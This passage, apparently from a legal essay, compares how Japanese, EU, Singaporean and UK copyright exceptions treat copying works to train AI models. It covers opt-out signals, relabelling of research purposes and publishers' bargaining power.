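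The conditions mainly concern what happens to the copies. The developer needs lawful access, so it can't get around a paywall, and it generally may not use copies it knows to be infringing. It may not use its own copies for any other purpose, and it may share them only so that others can verify the results or join collaborative research or study. These conditions cleanly separate training from reposting, because a developer that puts its training file online loses the exception.

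Tuning the model on Colin's stories fits the definition of data analysis almost word for word, because the stories are used as examples of ghost stories to make a program better at ghost stories. The exception has no proviso for harm to authors and no rule about coexisting enjoyment. Colin could complain if the model reproduced a story, but the exception itself gives him no way to stop the tuning.

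The United Kingdom's exception, introduced in 2014, is much narrower. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research, so a single commercial aim disqualifies the copy. The statute also covers later changes of purpose. The researchers who copied Ruth's forum to study pain would infringe copyright when they used the file for a commercial chatbot, even if they had sincerely intended only research when they copied it.

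The company that tuned a model on Colin's stories could not use this exception if it made its copies in Britain. Colin wants that result, but it doesn't depend on whether the model imitates him. The same rule would stop the company from copying his stories to count the adjectives for a commercial dictionary. A university could tune the same imitative model for research, as long as it didn't then sell the stories.

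The British government considered replacing this rule with something closer to Article 4. Its preferred option was an exception for data mining with an opt-out and more transparency about training data. Kochetkov reports that the consultation drew over 11,500 responses, with 88 per cent of respondents wanting developers to need a licence in every case and 3 per cent supporting the government's option. People who answer a consultation on copyright are not a random sample of the public, so these figures are weak evidence of the public mandate Kochetkov thinks they suggest. In March 2026 the government said the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, and it left the 2014 rule in place.

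### Relabelling and its limits

When a law names a permitted purpose, every copier has a reason to claim it. The company that wants to imitate Colin's style will say that it is analysing data, which isn't false, because tuning involves statistical analysis. "Research" can be interpreted just as loosely. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* points out that EU legislation has very little formal definition of scientific research, although the idea has been in EU law for over 30 years.

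A company can also benefit from copying done by a research body. Stability AI trained its image model Stable Diffusion on data from LAION. Under the directive, a research body can't rely on Article 3 if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results, but LAION published its dataset for everyone, so no company needed preferential access. Singapore's ban on sharing copies might not have applied either, because LAION shared links.

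Defenders of these laws can reply that the label is only the first hurdle. Each statute has further conditions:

| Rule | Lawful access required? | Can the author opt out? | Does harm to the author count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Not in the text | No, though evading technical barriers may matter under the proviso | Yes, if unreasonable |
| EU, Article 3 | Yes | No | Through the three-step test |
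| EU, Article 4 | Yes | Yes | Through the three-step test |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Not as a separate condition |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Not as a separate condition, but only non-commercial research qualifies |

The lawful access requirement limits developers that want books or subscription newspapers. It gives Ruth and Colin almost no protection, because they put their writing where anyone could read it.

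An opt-out is a better answer to relabelling, because an author who has validly refused doesn't have to prove the company's real purpose. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the EU's opt-out as a compromise that lets developers work without individual licences while authors keep some control. Biga concedes that the opt-out needs clear, standardised signals. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) says that no agreed standard exists and that developers don't respect the tools already available. This may be improving, since Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common signal against training, though it won't cover live retrieval.

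Refusing can also harm a publisher. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar for concluding that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because they can block chatbots' crawlers. Szpunar himself noted that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so a site that blocks them may become harder to find. Schrepel argues that a publisher that blocks them risks losing most of its readers, while the chatbot can draw on another publisher. The objection is strongest for retrieval. A site can refuse training through Google-Extended, a setting that Google says doesn't affect search results, so opting out under Article 4 may do the site much less harm.

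Biga also points out that copyright still applies to what a trained system generates, so the law can protect authors at the output stage too, which may be more effective than protecting them at the training stage. Output protection works if the system reproduces an author's expression, but it doesn't help Colin, because a new story in his style may not infringe copyright.

The harm provisos could in principle deal with both relabelling and imitation. The legislature has narrowed the question, but a judge who must decide whether harm is "unreasonable" still has to weigh interests, much as an American judge does under the fourth fair use factor. Like the replacement theories in American law, the provisos are also harder to apply to people who sell nothing.

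A statute also can't settle how generally to describe what a copier is doing. The same training run can be described as analysing forty texts or as equipping a product to write ghost stories. The Japanese guidance deals with this better than the other rules, because a developer that also wants to give people the authors' expression to enjoy can't qualify for the exception by choosing the more technical description. But a developer can still say it wanted only the style, and if the model's output supports this, it keeps the exception.
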